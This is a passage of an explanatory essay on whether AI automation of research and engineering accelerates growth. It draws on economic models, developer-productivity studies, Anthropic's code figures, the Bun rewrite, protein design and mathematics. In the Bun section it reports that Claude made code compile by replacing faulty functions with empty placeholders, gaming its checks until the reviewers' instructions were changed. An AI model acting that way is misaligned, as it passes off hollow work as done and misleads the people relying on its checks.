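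Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to measure this from American data. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, while machines and people improved as they actually did, 87% of the productivity growth in private business up to 2023 would not have happened. This suggests that better machines for the same tasks soon stop helping much, and that most growth comes from giving machines new tasks. Extending automation from design to testing and construction may therefore matter more than improving design software further. The estimate isn't very secure, because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks were automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

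They then used the model to project future growth. If automation continues as it has in the past, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as quickly as the computer industry has, growth keeps accelerating and income becomes infinite around 2060. This explosion comes only when the last weak links disappear. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that these projections are too slow. The fastest scenario has growth of 13% a year by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% because he thinks machines will take over tasks sooner than Jones assumes.

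### Bottlenecks inside research

The tasks in a research project can hold one another back too. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models a laboratory that can spend a fixed budget on human work or machines. He finds that AI's effect depends on how many of the tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how strongly the tasks it can't do hold back the rest.

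If AI and other machines get 1% better at tasks they already do, progress speeds up by 1% multiplied by their share of the research budget. If their share is 20%, progress speeds up by 0.2%. As machines get better and cheaper, that share shrinks, so each further improvement helps less.

Automating more tasks has a much larger effect, because the laboratory can spend what it saves on the work that remains. If bottlenecks are as strong as in the example with ρ at −1, AI that does 30% of the tasks for free makes progress about twice as fast. At 50% progress is four times as fast, and at 90% it is a hundred times as fast, so people who agree on the model can still disagree wildly about the future. The 90% result assumes that the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the last tenth of the work and get ten times as much of it done. It might manage this by hiring more technicians, but a larger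 budget can't shorten a year of following a patient to five weeks.

### A century of progress in a decade?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links. AI researchers and executives expect large effects within decades or even years, while some economists forecast that output will be only about 4% higher by 2040. Economists also disagree with each other: Jones and Tonetti cite one estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and another that it will add 0.7 points.

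In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse, who are among the optimists, think AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide. They estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast, as developers use more computing, find more efficient algorithms and improve models after their main training. Once AI does as much research as people do, combined research effort should therefore grow at close to AI's rate.

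If λ is 1 and β is 3.1, the figures that Bloom and colleagues collected for the whole economy imply that a century of growth at 1.25% a year would fit into a decade only if research effort were about 120 times its present level throughout that decade. This estimate allows for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. AI's thinking could plausibly grow that much, but the equation covers research effort of every kind, including experiments. In Benjamin Jones's model, with the same bottlenecks as before, AI would have to do about 91% of research tasks at no cost to have the same effect as multiplying research effort by 120.

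MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, with more in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and less in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. They also expect institutions to lag. During the pandemic, American regulators met to consider the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law required 15 days' notice of the meeting. If technology advanced by a century on average, software could therefore advance by several centuries and medicine by perhaps a decade or two. Whether that counts as speeding up technology broadly depends on which fields people care about.

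### Is research the right place to look?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett agree that AI could cause explosive growth, but they don't expect most of it to come from research. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they attribute roughly a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988 to research spending, about half to more equipment per worker, and the rest to things like better management and learning on the job. They also argue that most research jobs involve a lot besides thinking. A medical scientist prepares samples, runs equipment and supervises staff, so an AI system that could do the whole job could probably do most other jobs too. By then, companies would already be using AI throughout the economy.

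A rough calculation supports them. By estimates for the whole economy, doubling research effort everywhere would eventually make technology about a quarter more advanced than it would otherwise be. If workers earn 60% of national income, doubling the workforce by adding AI workers would raise output by about half, even with no more equipment, and much sooner. But research is only about 3% of the economy, so doubling it would take far fewer workers, and each AI worker may still be better used there.

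Erdil and Barnett's figure for research may also be too low, because statisticians find spillovers hard to trace. Some of the new equipment was worth buying only because researchers had improved it. AI could also automate its own development well before it can prepare samples, and the resulting better systems could then learn to do the rest. Their argument is stronger against the idea that automated research would transform the economy while every other job stayed the same, which is close to what "by itself" means here.

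Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that even broad automation will be quick. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing an AI method, building a useful product with it, and getting people to adopt the product. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had rebuilt their factories around small motors on each machine and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because companies and regulators will want evidence from real use, which takes time to collect.

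Charles Jones gives the example of driverless cars, which completed a desert race organised by the American military in 2005 but are still replacing human drivers only gradually more than twenty years later. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* similarly argues that an economy full of AI scientists would have many more ideas, but those ideas would face the same barriers to implementation as before.

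In office work and software, AI seems likely to spread faster than electricity did, since people can use it on computers they already own. New companies can also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones that are slow to change. The case is weaker for hospitals, power stations and aircraft, where new companies have to satisfy the same regulators and build the same kinds of equipment as existing ones.

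Slow adoption also matters more for some meanings of "technology" than for others. If technology means what engineers know how to make, it can advance quickly while few people use the results. Economists usually measure the productivity of what people use, so a new design doesn't count until it is used.

### When chips, factories and output join the loop

The strongest reply to the pessimists is a model in which the slow parts speed up too. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, divide research into sectors that help one another. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

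Feedback loops that would each fade on their own can accelerate progress when combined, as in Cunningham and colleagues' diagram of AI research. If each 1% improvement in AI software leads to another 0.8% through software research and 0.3% through faster chips, the total is 1.1%. That is more than the initial 1%, so progress accelerates as long as neither loop weakens.

In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if machines take over new tasks quickly enough. Charles Jones and Tonetti would probably agree with that condition, since growth also explodes in their own model once the weak links are gone. They therefore disagree with Davidson and colleagues mostly about how quickly machines can take over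 the remaining tasks, which none of the models can determine.

Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could keep AI progress accelerating. It gives rough odds of about 50% for better software alone, about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips. These odds are judgements, but they rise as the loops involve more of the physical economy.

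That makes the model weak evidence for automated engineering by itself. The chip-production loop needs factories, power stations and the money to build them. In the economic loop, research budgets grow with output, whereas "by itself" means that budgets stay what they would have been anyway. An advanced chip factory also takes roughly two to four years to build, so a six-year explosion would leave time for only two or three rounds of new factories unless construction became much faster too.

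## What has AI-assisted engineering sped up so far?

Developers write far more code with AI tools, but they release only somewhat more software, and people use new apps no more than they used to. Engineers in AI research also produce many times as much code, but the research has sped up much less. Mathematics has moved much faster, probably because mathematicians can check proofs easily and don't need to build anything.

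### From lines of code to users

Software is the easiest field to measure because developers leave a record of almost every step. They save changes in small batches called commits, then open a pull request to ask colleagues to review some of the changes and merge them into the shared code. Every so often they publish a release, a numbered version of the program for other people to use.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) analysed these records for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, an interactive agent writes and edits code alongside the developer, and an autonomous agent works on a task independently and returns a pull request. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted each tool.

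| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not applicable | 1.3 times |

The economists matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer who had been active on the same date a year earlier. They avoided current non-users because many may have been using AI privately. People also tend to pick up new tools when they are busy, which would exaggerate the effect. To estimate this bias, the economists applied the same method to Docker, a packaging tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. The rise for interactive agents was 109%, so busyness can't explain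 most of the gain.

The headline rise of 180% in commits needs careful reading because it adds together three effects measured on different groups of developers. It also averages percentages, which gives occasional programmers a lot of weight. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

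The fall from commits to releases is consistent with weak links. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code coming into each step and the human work done there. This corresponds to a ρ of −3 in Aghion and colleagues' equation, a tighter bottleneck than the −1 used in most of the earlier examples. If half of all tasks became free and nobody changed tasks, output would rise by 26%, instead of doubling as it would with a ρ of −1. The estimate comes from autocomplete alone, and Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised. Agents did better in the middle steps than the model predicted, since they can also take over some of the work after coding. The bottleneck may loosen further if agents become good at reviewing code and preparing releases.

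The gain shrinks again before it reaches users. Apple's app store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled. Yet each month's new apps together attracted no more ratings or downloads in their first three months than those of earlier months had. During 2025, the share of apps in Apple's store with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

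Demirer and colleagues take this rising share as evidence that the extra apps aren't giving people a better match for their tastes either. That goes a little far, because if the number of new apps doubled while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings would still have risen by a third. But total use did not rise, perhaps because the extra apps are poor or because people have only so much attention for new ones. The figures also leave out software that companies write for themselves and improvements to existing apps.

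### A company that doubled its output

The steps between writing code and releasing it are easier to see inside a company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software firm whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm put no limit on spending on AI tools. The firm's records cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

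The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that the increase didn't come from people splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a public target. Longer hours explained little of the increase.

To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues in the same months. They found an immediate rise of about 12%, which grew to about 50% as developers used the tools more. The rest of the doubling occurred among all developers at the same time, and some of it may have come from AI too, for example through better models or automatic reviewers. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only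 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

Reviewers could not keep up, because the firm's pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. People went from reviewing 89% of pull requests to 68%, and from leaving written comments on 39% to 21%. By the end, AI systems were reviewing 84%. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes, known as reverts, did not rise. This makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but developers usually revert a change because something has visibly broken, so code that will be hard to maintain in three years wouldn't show up in the revert rate. The study also did not measure what customers got from the extra changes.

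The two studies suggest different reasons why the gains grow. At this firm they grew with use, and the gap between AI users and non-users did not widen after new models came out. On GitHub, the gain for early adopters of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, levelled off and then rose sharply when a better model, Opus 4.5, came out. The GitHub evidence seems stronger on this point, because by early 2026 the firm had only 36 developers working without AI for comparison. If better models are responsible, the gains should keep growing as models improve, whereas gains from learning to use a tool eventually level off.

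### When developers refuse to work without AI

A randomised trial avoids the bias that arises when developers choose whether to use AI. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

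This result applies to older tools. In a second trial, begun in August 2025, tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals included no effect (METR, 2026). METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for that reason, and one avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

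Surveys are easier to run than trials, but the first trial is a good reason to distrust them. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured effects, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

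Some individual projects have sped up far more than these averages. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he had Claude translate all 535,496 lines in May 2026:

1. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and had Claude write a guide.
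2. He tried the method on three files.
3. Claude translated all 1,448 files. For each one, two other copies of Claude looked for reasons why the new code was wrong.
4. Claude worked through about 16,000 errors that prevented the program from compiling.
5. Claude fixed the program until it passed every one of Bun's existing tests, which make over a million separate checks.

Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, while Sumner read their output and corrected the process. At one point Claude got code to compile by replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders, much as EURISKO had exploited its tests. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions, and Claude stopped doing this.

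The job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in computing at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. That is about $55,000 per engineer-year saved, well below what an experienced American programmer earns. The translation introduced 19 known faults, mostly where code looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, and his team has fixed them. The new version also fixes 128 old bugs and runs 2% to 5% faster.

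A year's work in 11 days is a speed-up of 33 times, but that figure leaves out the checking that followed. Claude Code began using the new version of Bun on 17 June, and the programmer Simon Willison found it in his own copy. He noticed that on 19 July, 66 days after the code was finished, the latest full release of Bun still predated the rewrite, though a preview was available. If a translation by hand had needed the same 66 days after the code was finished, the whole project would have been 5.6 times as fast with AI. Any further delay before release would lower that figure.

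Translation also suits AI unusually well, because the old program defines exactly what the new one should do and the tests already exist. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, but the code is public and anyone can run it. He says that without AI his team would never have attempted the rewrite and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. So, as in chip design, part of the gain was a more ambitious project rather than an earlier finish.

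### Anthropic's code and its research

AI companies have the most experience with these tools. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In September it was over 90%, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which reports on the company's securities filing. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

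These figures measure who writes the code and how much of it there is, but a line of code has no fixed value, and Claude may write ten lines where a person would have written five. Because code now takes less effort, engineers may also add tests or tools they would previously have skipped. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research, where much depends on choosing what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of that choice at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the researchers' judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

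By its own rating, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August. This figure comes closer to measuring research, but it shows who did the work, not how much sooner it was finished. Anthropic could hand over a quarter of its tasks without finishing any project earlier if the remaining tasks were the slow ones.

Anthropic's estimate of its own speedup is much lower than its code figures. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

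This is compatible with engineers' claim in the spring that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require a roughly 40-fold gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that people working about five times as fast would be enough.

Under the formula for a single project, the two estimates are closer than they look. A 40-fold gain doubles the pace if people's work takes up 51% of the time, and a fivefold gain doubles it if the share is 62.5%. A fourfold gain would make progress 1.6 times as fast at the first share and 1.9 times as fast at the second. Both results are probably too high, since engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. This is only a rough check, because research doesn't really happen in a single line of steps, but it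 shows how a large gain for staff can become a modest one for the company.

Outside measurements do not establish how large the effect is. Epoch AI examined the work of 41 contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of their working days that rated 12 hours or more on Epoch AI's scale of engineering effort rose from 7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI says this is not causal evidence, because nobody knows how long the same work would have taken without AI.

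AI models have been improving faster. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. But the acceleration began when AI still wrote very little of the code at AI companies, and ten months before Anthropic released its first coding agent. It coincided with the rise of models trained to reason at length before answering. AI assistance is unlikely to have started the acceleration, though it may have helped sustain it.

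### Proteins, a coolant and a rocket engine

When the product is physical, someone has to make each design before anyone can be sure it works. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, a job that usually needs specialised software. Each protein was meant to bind, or attach, to a particular target molecule, as many medicines do. Specialised models still helped supply the sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found signs of binding for all five targets, and about 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

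At that rate, a laboratory has to make and test about nine proteins to find one that binds. As with drugs in trials, raising the success rate may therefore help more than designing proteins faster. A protein that binds is also still far from being a medicine, as rentosertib's years of trials show.

Some new materials now take less time to develop. In 2025 Microsoft announced that its AI system had found a new coolant for data centres in about 200 hours, and that chemists had then made a working prototype in under four months. Microsoft said that finding such a coolant would otherwise have taken months or years, so by its estimate the whole project became much faster. Most of the remaining time is laboratory work. If making the coolant took nearly all of the four months, the search was only about 6% of the total, and an instant search would have saved little more than another week.

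The engineering company LEAP 71 had a similar success with a small rocket engine in 2024. Its software produced the design in less than two weeks from the final specification, and a 3D printer made the engine in copper. The engine worked on its first test firing that June. The software applied physical models and design rules that engineers had written down, and didn't use a language model. A short test firing is much less demanding than the repeated tests an engine must pass before anyone trusts it with a satellite.

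All three results come from the organisations that built the systems, and companies seldom publicise designs that failed. The results show that automated design can produce things that work, but we can't tell from them how much faster physical engineering has become on average.

### Does cheap checking explain the difference?

Mathematicians can finish a proof without a factory or test stand, and a computer can check every step if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

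At an annual rate, this is 16 times the best earlier year and at least 68 times the average, a far larger acceleration than anyone has measured in released software. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples (single cases that prove a conjecture false) made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The count is a limited measure of mathematical progress. It covers problems that mathematicians had already stated precisely, and it doesn't include new theories or good new questions. The list is also finite, and at the same pace the remaining 68 problems would last about 13 months, although the hardest are probably among them. A new tool that works through a backlog can produce a very fast year without raising the long-run growth rate.

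Easy checking helps after training as well as during it, because people can let a model try many approaches and keep whatever passes, without reading all the failures. Chan and colleagues point out that feedback may be slower, noisier and more expensive in fields such as biology.

The best evidence that checking matters comes from within software, where the same people use the same tools throughout. A computer can quickly check whether code runs and passes its tests, and the amount of code has risen most. A colleague needs longer to judge whether a change is sensible, and work piled up at that stage at the firm in He and colleagues' paper. Only users can show whether an app is worth having, and their use of new apps hasn't grown. Bun also fits this pattern, since its tests let a computer do most of the checking.

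But checking can't be the whole explanation. AI companies have concentrated on programming because they do a lot of it themselves and can sell the tools to other firms. Programmers have also published an enormous amount of code for models to learn from. And in some fields checking is quick but there is little left to gain. A computer can measure the wires in a chip layout almost at once, yet AI has shortened them by only a few per cent, because engineers and older software had already made most of the possible reductions.

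Progress can also be quick where checking results is slow, if people have already checked enough of them. Measuring the structure of a single protein can take a laboratory months or years. But by 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold had learned to predict structures with great accuracy, because biologists had spent half a century measuring well over 100,000 of them and putting the results in a public database. Few branches of engineering have a comparable record of what was built, how it was tested and how it failed, and companies usually don't share the records they have.
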